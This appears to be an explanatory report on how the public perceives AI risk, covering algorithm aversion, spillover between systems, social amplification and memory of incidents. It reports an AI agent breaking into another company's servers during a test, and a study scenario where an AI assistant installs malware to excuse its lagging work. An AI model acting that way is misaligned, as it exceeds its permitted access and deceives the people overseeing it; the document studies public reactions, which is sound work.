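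Experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful, and they felt better about them. They also weighed risk differently. In the public's overall judgements, risk counted half as much as benefit, and in the experts' it counted a third as much. In simplified form:

public: overall judgement = benefit − ½ × risk

experts: overall judgement = benefit − ⅓ × risk

Suppose a news story made a use of AI seem two points riskier but no less useful. On these weights, the public's judgement of it would fall as much as if it had become one point less useful, and the experts' judgement as much as if it had become two thirds of a point less useful. An expert who agreed with the public about how risky and how useful something was would therefore still like it more.

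The gap does not show that the public is wrong. The participants were judging possible futures, which have no accident record. An AI researcher asked about risk "for you personally" may also have less to lose than a translator or a clerk. Brauner and colleagues also asked about the risk to society, but dropped that question because the answers closely matched those about personal risk.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the same team, describes the German public's views in more detail. Participants saw more risk than benefit on average, and their overall view was negative, according to Dolan (2025) in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*. They liked the idea of AI that improves health, keeps older people company by talking with them or helps with everyday tasks. They disliked AI in warfare and AI that makes life-and-death decisions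 or monitors private life. Asked what AI governance should focus on, 45% chose human control and oversight, the most common choice.

Each point of benefit counted twice as much as each point of risk in participants' overall judgements, but their view was still negative because they saw few benefits. Risk and benefit together explained over 96% of the variation in overall judgements. A figure that high is almost certainly based on the average scores of the 71 statements, so Sjöberg's objection applies here too.

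If the weights hold for real events, an AI failure that makes a product look useless could damage its reputation more than one that makes it look dangerous to the same degree. Brauner and colleagues did not test this, because they compared statements with each other and did not show anyone a failure. Their outcome measure is also a general judgment of whether something is good or bad, and people can approve of a technology overall while still fearing it.

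### Whether familiarity lowers fear

Familiarity could make people calmer about AI, or it could just help them recognise its faults. The scenario survey by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University is mostly about recognition. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot named Waso. Half read only what the user was trying to do and had to suggest what might go wrong, and the other half also read about the failure.

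In the first group, 26.7% of answers mentioned made-up facts and 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Very few mentioned harmful ways of collecting data, or developers who don't make clear what a system can and can't do. Malicious use also rarely came up, although it was the most frequent cause in the researchers' earlier count of real incidents. The study design may have contributed, since most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves using a system maliciously.

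The pattern fits what people can see. Regular chatbot users eventually notice a mistake, but nothing on the screen shows where the training data came from. In the survey, 93% had used generative AI. The few who had not were more likely to mention data collection, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". Evidently, people who avoid AI can know about a problem that its users overlook, perhaps because that problem is why they avoid it.

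In that sample, 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center finding that Li and colleagues cite. The results therefore probably overstate how readily the general public would recognise a bad output.

Despite knowing about these faults, most users had a good opinion of both what generative AI can do and its effect on the world, while most non-users had a bad opinion of both. Dolan likewise reports that Germans who were more familiar with AI saw more benefit in it and less threat. These findings don't show that familiarity reduces fear, because people who dislike AI tend not to use it, and the same pattern would appear even if using it changed nobody's mind. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Knowledge and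 use may have different effects, and surveys that combine them as "familiarity" can't show which one matters.

The 1978 and 2013 versions of the original hazard study show how ratings of hazards other than AI changed over 35 years. The average rating for how unknown a risk was to the people exposed fell from 3.78 to 2.99, and people came to see the risks as older. Average dread hardly changed (2.85 to 2.84), and the order in which people ranked the 30 items by risk stayed much the same. But the share of judgements that an activity should be safer fell from 50% to 26%. Decades of experience with these hazards may have made people more willing to tolerate them without reducing their dread. Two other explanations are possible. Many of the activities did become safer, and the 1978 participants were a civic-minded group who may have set stricter standards.

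On this evidence, familiarity clearly makes some failures easier to name and may be associated with greater tolerance. The case that it reduces dread is weak, so there is little reason to expect people to stop fearing AI agents just because they use them every day.

### Ratings of AI and ratings of single incidents

People asked to rate "generative AI" as a hazard may be thinking of homework, job losses or a film, so two people who give it the same score may be judging different things. People asked about a specific incident, such as the Hugging Face breach, at least have a definite event to judge. Few single AI incidents seem to have been rated on dread and unknown risk, so researchers mostly have to guess how an incident would score from what they know about whole technologies.

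The Carnegie Mellon survey comes closest, but Li and colleagues did not measure dread. They asked whether people could foresee a failure and how likely they thought it was. The answers suggest that the details of an incident matter more than the type of fault. Two scenarios both involved a failure of common sense. When Waso claimed that no African country's name starts with K, participants worried about false beliefs and lost trust. When it gave a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, they worried about bodily injury. Newspaper readers would probably laugh at the first error and be alarmed by the second, even though both might come from the same weakness in the model.

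Participants generally thought the failures and their consequences likely, but they rated physical harms as less likely than other kinds. Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly because physical harm is rare in reported incidents and partly because people are more cautious when the stakes are high. One participant said they used AI for recipes but would not do so for a guest with an allergy. Every participant who read about students using Waso to write their essays thought this very likely, but only one thought the same of a chatbot that answered in gibberish. Likelihood and dread can clearly differ, since cheating on homework is among the most likely AI failures but frightens very few people.

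Concrete stories may also make risks seem more likely. In an earlier study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, people who considered a list of chatbot risks thought most of them unlikely. Li and colleagues found the opposite and attributed the difference to their use of realistic scenarios. If they are right, a vivid report about one failure could raise perceived risk more than a general warning about the same danger. But the two studies differed in other ways, and neither tested this directly.

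Hussain and colleagues estimated how risky 15,031 BBC headlines would seem without asking people to rate them, by averaging the predicted riskiness of the words in each. The highest-scoring headlines were about subjects such as war, murder and crime, which is plausible, but the researchers did not check the scores against readers' reactions. The method would also work poorly for AI incidents because averaging the words loses who did what to whom, so "AI stops hackers" and "Hackers stop AI" would get almost the same score.

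The scales may need changes to suit AI. Several of the original questions are about death: whether it is immediate or delayed, whether one person dies or many, and how certain death is. These questions suit a fatal car crash but not MiDAS, the Michigan fraud-detection system, where the harm was poverty and lost homes. Carbone and colleagues replaced some of the wording about death with questions about harmful effects and how many people are exposed, but kept a question on fatal consequences.

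Alignment failures are also hard to rate. Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, so a participant who rated only what happened would have to give it a very low score for fatality. A participant who thought about what similar agents could do next time might score it much higher because of its signal value, meaning how much it seems to reveal about the danger of the whole technology.

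## How people generalise from one AI failure to AI as a whole

Slovic used the idea of signal value to explain how an accident that does little damage can still alarm people. In *Perception of risk*, he argued that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people feel they understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning of worse to come.

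Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, and experts expected few later cancer deaths, if any. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter and more expensive regulation of the whole industry, and increased opposition to nuclear power. In the research Slovic described, people rated how much an accident involving each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning to society. The ratings tended to be highest for hazards that scored high on both dread and unknown risk.

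All of this work concerned hazards other than AI, and there seem to be no published ratings of AI incidents for signal value. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people learn of one system's failure and then judge that system or a different one.

### Losing confidence in a system that makes mistakes

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this preference. Its five studies had 2,367 participants, who predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the studies, participants were randomly assigned to see practice forecasts by a statistical model, a human, both or neither. Participants then chose whether a bonus would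 depend on the model's next forecasts or on a human's, which were usually their own but in one study were someone else's.

In all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than humans. The humans' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better.

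Psychologists often report the size of such an effect as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dietvorst and colleagues' published test results imply that seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it by a *d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Only one of the four studies showed a clear drop in confidence in the human after people saw the human perform.

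Disappointment alone does not explain the difference. In one study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and the human to rank 17. Both fell short, with the model getting six right and the human two. Another explanation is that people expect a human to improve. Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, and someone who believes an algorithm can't learn has more reason to expect it to repeat an error.

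Algorithm aversion can also begin before anyone sees an algorithm make a mistake. An abstract on The Living Library's website lists several other causes, including a wish to decide for oneself and moral discomfort with judgement by algorithms.

People seem to trust today's chatbots much more readily. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the experiment that compared chatbot and human advisers, participants trusted a chatbot 83% of the time and a human 65%. The human advisers were other participants, so this doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than experts.

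In other experiments, the chatbot was either consistently right or consistently wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later trusted the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one. Trust generally started high and fell only when people had evidence of errors. A publicised failure may therefore matter most to users who have never been able to check their own chatbot's answers.

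Some mistakes also seem more revealing than they are. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an abstract describing experiments in which people concluded too much from AI failures at tasks that are easy for humans. A person who can't add up probably can't do calculus either, but an AI system's abilities don't follow the same order of difficulty. People may therefore have thought the chatbot that claimed no African country's name starts with K was useless, even if it was good at much harder tasks.

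People can regain confidence after a failure, at least in a single machine. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot that failed at a task and then succeeded. The later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability, which the researchers measured partly through participants' bets. But newspapers have little reason to report that an AI agent finished its work without incident, so people who know agents only from the news may never see the successes.

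### Judging other systems by one

Spillover occurs when one system's failure changes how people judge another system. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on failures in government services. In one, 202 people who worked or had trained in technology read a news story based on the MiDAS affair. Half read that an algorithm had wrongly accused people of benefit fraud, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make the same kind of error in their own state.

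On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.30 for the algorithm and 4.78 for the person (*d* = 0.34). In the other main studies, which included two representative US samples, the effect size ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan also said they were less willing to apply for those benefits where they lived than parents who read that a person had made the same mistake (*d* = 0.55).

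According to Longoni and colleagues, people generalise from one algorithm's failure to others because they think algorithms are much alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people are (*d* = 0.96). Those who knew more about AI were no less likely to generalise. In another study, some participants read that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the rated chance of another algorithm failing from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not clearly different from the 4.45 for a person.

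Every group in the main studies read about a failure, so some of the gap could come from people's existing distrust of government algorithms. But that would not easily explain why one note about contractors removed most of the gap.

Human oversight removed the effect too. When a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, participants rated an error as no more likely than when a person worked alone. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports a similar result for human experts who had AI support. An expert's failure lowered trust in the expert but did not significantly lower trust in the AI, though the study did not test whether the two effects differed. Still, when an AI agent acts alone, there is no obvious human to blame, so people may generalise from its failures more readily than from those of a tool that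 advises someone.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) used a story much closer to an alignment failure, in which an office assistant installs malware on company equipment to give itself an excuse for falling behind with its work. Some participants read that the assistant was an AI and others that it was human. Comparison groups read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and did its job, so these experiments, unlike the benefits studies, could measure the effect of the bad behaviour itself.

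Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to do bad things, such as break the law. In the first experiment, 720 people rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people rated all AIs and all humans. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean that people expected worse behaviour.

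| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Participants thought worse of an assistant that committed sabotage, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between AI and human assistants. Sabotage by one AI also made them think worse of all AIs (*d* of roughly 0.8, calculated from the published averages), but sabotage by one human did not detectably change their view of humanity.

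Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. Another explanation is that participants knew little about AIs but had met thousands of humans, so one more human could hardly change their minds. Even after the sabotage, participants expected AIs in general to behave better than humans in general. The experiments measured moral judgements about a fictional event straight after people had read about it, so they don't show whether people became more afraid or whether the effect lasted a week.

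Experience with real systems may produce the same result. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment by de Santana and colleagues in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, they became less willing to use unrelated ones.

### Why algorithmic bias may cause less outrage

People may draw broad conclusions from an AI failure without being especially angry about it. In 2018 the press reported that an experimental Amazon hiring tool marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon abandoned the tool and said it had never used it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based a fictional story on this case. In the story, a company hires almost no women because either an algorithm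 or a human recruiter gives them low ratings.

In the main test, 770 Americans rated their outrage from 0 to 100, averaging 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the recruiter (*d* = 0.42). People also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. Five further studies on race, age and gender found the same pattern. Their effects ranged from *d* = 0.80 in the smallest study, with 122 people, to *d* = 0.26 in a roughly representative British sample of 1,503. The British result is probably the better guide to the general public.

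The main test calls for some caution because Bigman and colleagues recruited more participants when the first 240 did not show a clear difference in outrage. But they registered this decision publicly, and the results survived a correction for multiple tests.

A later paper, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), contradicts part of the explanation. In its four studies, with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. It is unclear why the result reversed, but people may sometimes think of the algorithm as a machine and sometimes as the work of its programmers. In one of the original studies, participants were more outraged when the programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

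Less outrage after a bias incident could still matter a great deal. Participants in the original research were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination when an algorithm caused it, and Bigman and colleagues worry that people will be less inclined to act together against unfair treatment. An employer might therefore face less public pressure over a biased algorithm than over a biased manager, even if the algorithm rejected far more people.

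This is consistent with the evidence on spillover, because blame and generalisation are different judgements. People may be less angry at a sexist algorithm than at a sexist recruiter, yet still suspect that other companies' algorithms have the same fault. In the second sabotage experiment, participants judged the AI saboteur slightly less harshly than the human one (5.17 against 5.58 on the scale of expected bad behaviour), but only the AI's sabotage damaged the reputation of its whole group. Bias incidents could therefore increase general distrust of AI without producing much of a campaign against any one company. No study seems to have measured outrage and spillover together for a real case of bias.

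### When generalising is a mistake

Whether it is reasonable to generalise from an incident depends on how much more likely the incident would be if the wider fear were true than if it were false. In an invented example, 10% of AI developers have agents that often exceed their limits, and the other 90% have agents that rarely do. One developer announces that an agent has broken into another company's servers. The table covers 1,000 such developers, first if they test very little and then if they test widely and publish what they find.

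| | Number of developers | Announce an incident with little testing | Announce an incident with wide testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents often exceed limits | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Agents rarely exceed limits | 900 | 45 | 540 |
| Chance that a developer with an incident has agents that often exceed limits | | 40 ÷ 85 = 47% | 90 ÷ 630 = 14% |

With little testing, 40% of the developers with a serious problem announce an incident, against 5% of the rest. The incident is eight times likelier if the problem is serious, and it raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 47%. With wide testing, the figures are 90% and 60%. The incident is then only 1.5 times likelier if the problem is serious, and the chance rises to just 14%. The general rule is:

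odds after the incident = odds before × how many times likelier the incident is if the fear is true

The odds before the incident are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by eight gives 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or 14%.

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test with reduced safeguards, which makes an incident more likely at any developer. But OpenAI took a week to notice, which is harder to explain as a normal result of careful testing, so a reader could reasonably worry more about the delay than the break-in.

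Generalising to other developers takes another step. Suppose a second developer has a 60% chance of having a serious problem if the first does, perhaps because they train their models in similar ways, and about a 4.4% chance if the first doesn't. These numbers keep the second developer's starting probability at 10%. An incident that raises the first developer's probability to 47% then raises the second's to about 31%. If the two developers had nothing in common, the second's would stay at 10%.

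Knowing about only one case does not make it wrong to generalise. The government algorithms in the experiments probably differed, since agencies built their own or used various contractors. Leading AI companies are likely to have more in common, and many products run on the same few models. Anyone who guessed from the Hugging Face breach that other companies' models had done the same was right, as Anthropic and Meta soon confirmed.

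The way people hear about AI incidents makes them more likely to generalise wrongly. With very large numbers of agents at work, at least one will probably do something alarming in any given month, even if agents are generally safe. A reader who learns only that an AI somewhere has misbehaved therefore has little reason to change their view of AI as a whole. To judge how much to infer from an incident, readers would need to know how many agents ran without trouble, and news reports rarely include that number.

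### Whether public fear should guide policy

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued that public fear often leads governments astray. In his books *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), he describes how people rely on the availability heuristic and, when they feel strongly about a danger, give little thought to its probability. In one of his experiments, people stated how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some were told that the risk was one in 100,000 and others that it was one in a million. People offered far less than ten times as much to remove the larger risk, although it was ten times greater.

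Sunstein argues that politicians respond to public fears, so governments can spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. They can also create new dangers, since a rule that keeps people away from one hazard may push them towards another. He wants expert agencies, partly shielded from sudden public alarm, to compare the costs and benefits of each rule. On this view, a government would be making the same mistake if it concentrated on rogue AI agents after a dramatic break-in and ignored automated systems that wrongly cut off welfare payments.

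The research on algorithm aversion gives Sunstein some support because its tasks had right answers. In the first study, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves, so those who abandoned the model over a few errors usually gave up money.

Slovic replies that policy questions often have no such answer. He accepts that the public gets facts wrong, but argues that its idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns they leave out. Experts' ratings of risk tended to follow annual deaths, whereas ordinary people's also reflected qualities such as whether the risk was voluntary and whether it threatened future generations. Someone can know that a risk is tiny and still object to it because a company imposed it without asking.

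In 2006 Slovic, Dan Kahan and two other researchers published a critical review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people's views on risk express their values and their ideas of a good society, so handing decisions to experts would remove those values from democratic debate. Sunstein replied that governments should respect people's values but not their factual errors.

The two positions are closer than they seem, but it is hard to separate facts from values in a real case. Asking what would change a person's mind may help. If someone fears AI agents because of the Hugging Face breach, and feels better on learning how many agents run safely, the fear was mainly about probability. Another person might accept the same figures and still think that no company should run such tests when they put someone else's servers at risk. The calculation above could correct the first person's estimate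 of the risk, but it doesn't address the second person's objection.

Sunstein's remedy also requires experts to have reasonable estimates of the risk, as they usually do for arsenic. For alignment failures, they have no full count of incidents and little agreement about how bad the worst could be. Experts may still know much more than the public about how AI agents work, but they don't yet have a reliable estimate to compare public perceptions with.

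## Why some incidents are retold and remembered

An AI incident can frighten people and make them think worse of the whole technology, yet they may forget it within weeks. How long they remember it depends partly on whether others keep mentioning it and how much of the story remains in each retelling. The main experiments on retelling and memory used chemicals, nuclear power, product reviews and invented companies. None used an AI failure, so applying their findings to AI incidents is an extrapolation.

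### How a risk signal grows or fades

Social amplification is the process by which media, institutions and conversation strengthen or weaken a risk signal. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed the idea to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and large economic losses. The metaphor comes from communications theory, in which every transmitter changes a message a little before sending it on.

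"Stations" are the framework's term for the people and organisations that pass on a signal. They include scientists who assess the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist groups, public agencies, and friends and colleagues. A station takes in only part of the information it receives, interprets that part, attaches values to it and compares its interpretation with those of its peers. It may then act against the risk or decide to tolerate it.

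OpenAI both caused the Hugging Face breach and was the first to amplify it, since its description of the breach was already dramatic when it reached journalists. Reporters then chose which details to lead with, independent researchers added analysis, and readers presumably told their friends whatever had struck them most. When two more companies disclosed similar break-ins, journalists had a reason to return to the subject.

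Kasperson and colleagues expected four features of the information to matter: how much of it there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. Heavy coverage could raise concern even if it was balanced, because it draws attention away from other problems and reminds people of earlier failures. Public arguments between experts could make people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Nuclear power made people think of mushroom clouds, and AI agents may make them think of the rebellious machines of science fiction.

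The secondary effects of public reactions, such as lost sales, new rules, lawsuits and distrust of other technologies, can spread well beyond the organisation at fault. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

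Secondary effects can also increase the original risk. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. Bad publicity could similarly make AI developers less willing to look for failures or disclose them, so the failures would continue with fewer people monitoring them.

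The same process can also weaken the public's reaction to a hazard. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues gave smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in homes as examples of serious hazards that drew relatively little public interest. MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system, might be an AI example.

A framework that covers both outcomes is hard to prove wrong, and Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that they had no full theory to predict which events would grow. They also denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, yet their examples use experts' estimates as the standard of comparison. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still described the puzzle as strong public concern over events that technical experts assess as relatively minor. Experts can make that assessment with some confidence for contaminated cheese but not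 for alignment failures, so it is unclear whether the public has overreacted or underreacted to the Hugging Face breach.

### Cascades and campaigners

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a fear can spread through an availability cascade. People express a belief, which makes it more prominent in public discussion and so more plausible to others, who then express it too. Some join in because they know little about the subject and learn from what others seem to believe, which produces an informational cascade. People also want approval, so they may repeat the dominant view or keep quiet about their doubts, which produces a reputational cascade.

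An informational cascade can form even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose an AI product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. The first two people both have hints of danger and say so. The third person has a hint of safety, but two hints against one still make danger twice as likely as safety, so the third person agrees with the others. Everyone after that is in the same position, and their agreement adds no new information. If the product is safe, there is a one in nine chance (⅓ × ⅓) that the first two hints are both wrong and the whole group follows them.

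Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a disused canal where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and the local press began to report residents' fears for their health. In 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs started going door to door to organise protests. Later she and her neighbours planned a protest at the state capitol with two coffins, one child-sized. She wrote that this helped them stay in the news.

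Officials had little incentive to reassure the public. New York's governor was in a close race for re-election, and people who questioned the most alarming studies faced accusations of helping a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. The study later turned out to be badly flawed. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, setting aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

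Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that no one had yet proved the contamination ever put anyone at significant risk. Gibbs had drawn a different lesson in a new edition of her book in 1998, where she wrote that governments protect people from such poisoning only when people force them to.

Kuran and Sunstein call campaigners like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs". The term covers activists, companies, officials and anyone else who tries to start a cascade, whatever their mix of selfish and altruistic motives. In AI, it would fit the Westfield parents who pressed their daughters' school to act on AI-made nude images. Such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to a neglected problem, as Kuran and Sunstein accept. A more visible campaign might have helped the victims of MiDAS.

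Kuran and Sunstein's account of Love Canal is persuasive, but it is weak evidence of how often cascades happen. They chose three scares they thought excessive and explained them afterwards. They did not look at similar campaigns that failed, so their cases can't show whether an energetic organiser usually makes a difference. An AI incident could still be forgotten even if a determined campaigner publicised it.

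Values probably affect which stories catch on. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) argues, against Sunstein, that people's views on risk express their values. If so, a cascade may not spread beyond the group whose outlook it suits. Kuran and Sunstein allow for this with the idea of local cascades, which stay within one area or one set of activists. Readers of left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets could each be familiar with AI failures that the other group barely recognises.

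### What survives when people pass a story on

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) examined what happens to risk information in conversation, using a version of the children's game of telephone. The topic was triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical that participants knew nothing about. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles on triclosan's benefits and harms, then discussed the chemical freely with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. There were 15 chains, and the analysis covered up to ten people in each.

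Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, the second passed on 13, and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived. Facts disappeared fastest in the first two conversations. After that, each remaining fact had roughly a one in five chance of dropping out at each retelling.

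The chains also became less alike. Near the start, about 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth person this had risen to 87%. The people in one chain ended up talking about Greenpeace protests, those in another about breastfeeding, and those in a third about damage to the environment.

As people passed on information about triclosan, negative statements were lost more slowly than positive ones. Curves fitted by Moussaïd and colleagues imply that, by the tenth person, about 24% of the original number of negative statements remained, compared with 11% of the positive ones. Speakers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' views then shifted towards the tone of what they had heard.

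Moussaïd and colleagues put this into a simple model:

new view = old view + influence × (tone of message − old view)

Views run from 0 (no danger) to 1 (extreme danger), and a conversation's tone is the share of negative statements among its positive and negative ones. The experiment suggested an influence of about 0.45, meaning that a listener's view moves about 45% of the way towards the conversation's tone. Someone who starts at 0.40 and hears a conversation that is 80% negative would move to 0.40 + 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 0.58. That person then passes on a message slanted towards the new view. In simulations, a neutral message soon became worrying among worried people, and it became reassuring among unworried people. Retelling can therefore reduce or increase fear, depending on who retells the message.

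In the experiment, negative statements clearly made up a growing share of the conversations along the chains, but it is less clear that people at the end of a chain were more frightened than those at the start. Nobody knew what triclosan was, so the researchers could not measure participants' opinions of it beforehand and asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead. The results imply that a person who heard a message in line with their earlier opinion of those chemicals rated triclosan about 0.14 lower than chemicals in general.

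In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested the same idea with written messages about nuclear energy and food additives. They split 154 participants into 14 chains, seven for each topic. The first person in every chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Of the statements people passed on, 74% were negative for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives. The negative share grew significantly along the nuclear energy chains but not along the food additive chains.

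It is unclear whether dread speeds up amplification. Jagiello and Hills conclude that it does, but their direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how the negative share changed along the chain. With only seven chains per topic, the test could have missed one.

They also tried to correct the distortion. Each chain split in two at the sixth position, and in one branch the sixth person read the original balanced articles as well as the latest message. This cut the rate of distortion from 61% to 20% but did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements. People who knew more about a topic beforehand changed their minds less.

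*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, which used the same triclosan articles, found less amplification among people under acute stress. An alarming news event might therefore spread somewhat differently than laboratory conversations among calm people suggest.

If AI stories change as these did, retellings of the Hugging Face breach would soon omit the test, the reduced safeguards and the 41 servers, and keep something like "an AI hacked a company". That would be a serious loss for understanding alignment risk, because the details usually show whether an agent acted against its developer's wishes, and under what conditions. However, the experiments resemble conversation more than online sharing. *Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information* describes how many people on social media pass information to many others, often with a single click.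 A shared link preserves the original article, though only people who open it see the details.

### Examples that come easily to mind

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) named the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but other qualities also make things easy to recall.

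In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to famous people of one sex, and the other 20 to less famous people of the opposite sex. Listeners tended to think the sex with the famous names was the larger group, though it was smaller by one. The proposed explanation depends on famous names being easier to remember, so other participants tried to recall the names. Later studies that measured memory directly gave a less clear picture of how closely people's estimates follow what they can recall.

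Judgements about causes of death show a similar pattern. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. Murders get more publicity, and Kasperson and colleagues noted that people's estimates of the main causes of death tend to follow media coverage. This is consistent with coverage causing the errors, but doesn't prove it.

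For AI, this suggests that people will overestimate how common a kind of failure is when it has a famous example. They may overestimate how often AI agents break into other companies' computers because they remember the Hugging Face incident, and assume that software rarely stops benefit payments by mistake because they can't recall a case.

### Why stories outlast statistics

Readers often encounter both a statistic and a story about the same danger. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested which one keeps its influence longer. They told 985 people about three imaginary products, each with positive and negative reviews, and asked them to guess the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Without further information, the right answer was 50%.

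Participants then saw a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they saw a single review that told a story, such as one about a diner called Justin who got stale fish and a rude waiter. They saw nothing more about the third. They guessed immediately and again a day later, with a chance to win $30 for accuracy. They knew in advance that the information would matter the next day.

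At first the statistics had slightly more influence, moving people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points on average, compared with 18.3 for the stories. A day later the statistics' effect had fallen to 5.6 points and the stories' to 12.3. In the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), a statistic's effect fades by 73% in a day and a story's by 32%.

These rates can reverse the overall effect of what someone has read. For example, a newspaper reader might learn that the share of chatbot conversations about suicide that go wrong has fallen, and also read about one person who died. Suppose the statistic lowers the reader's estimate of the danger by 10 points and the story raises it by 6 (both numbers are invented).

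| | Statistic | Story | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading | −10 | +6 | 4 points less worried |
| One day later | −2.7 | +4.1 | 1.4 points more worried |

Overnight, the reader has forgotten more of one part of the evidence than of the rest, without learning anything new or changing their mind about the evidence.

Most of the gap came from people who could not recall the information at all. After a day, 61% of people correctly remembered that they had seen a story and whether it was positive or negative, while 27% did the same for a statistic. Only 7% could repeat the exact statistic. Emotion explains some of this, but probably not most of it, because 49% still correctly recalled stories written in a neutral tone.

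Graeber and colleagues put more weight on interference, in which similar memories compete with each other. Review figures for different products look much alike, whereas a detail such as stale fish belongs to only one product. The gap between stories and statistics widened when people had to deal with more products, and stories lost influence faster when they resembled each other. Imagining a typical review to go with a statistic did not change participants' first guesses, but it made the statistic's effect last longer.

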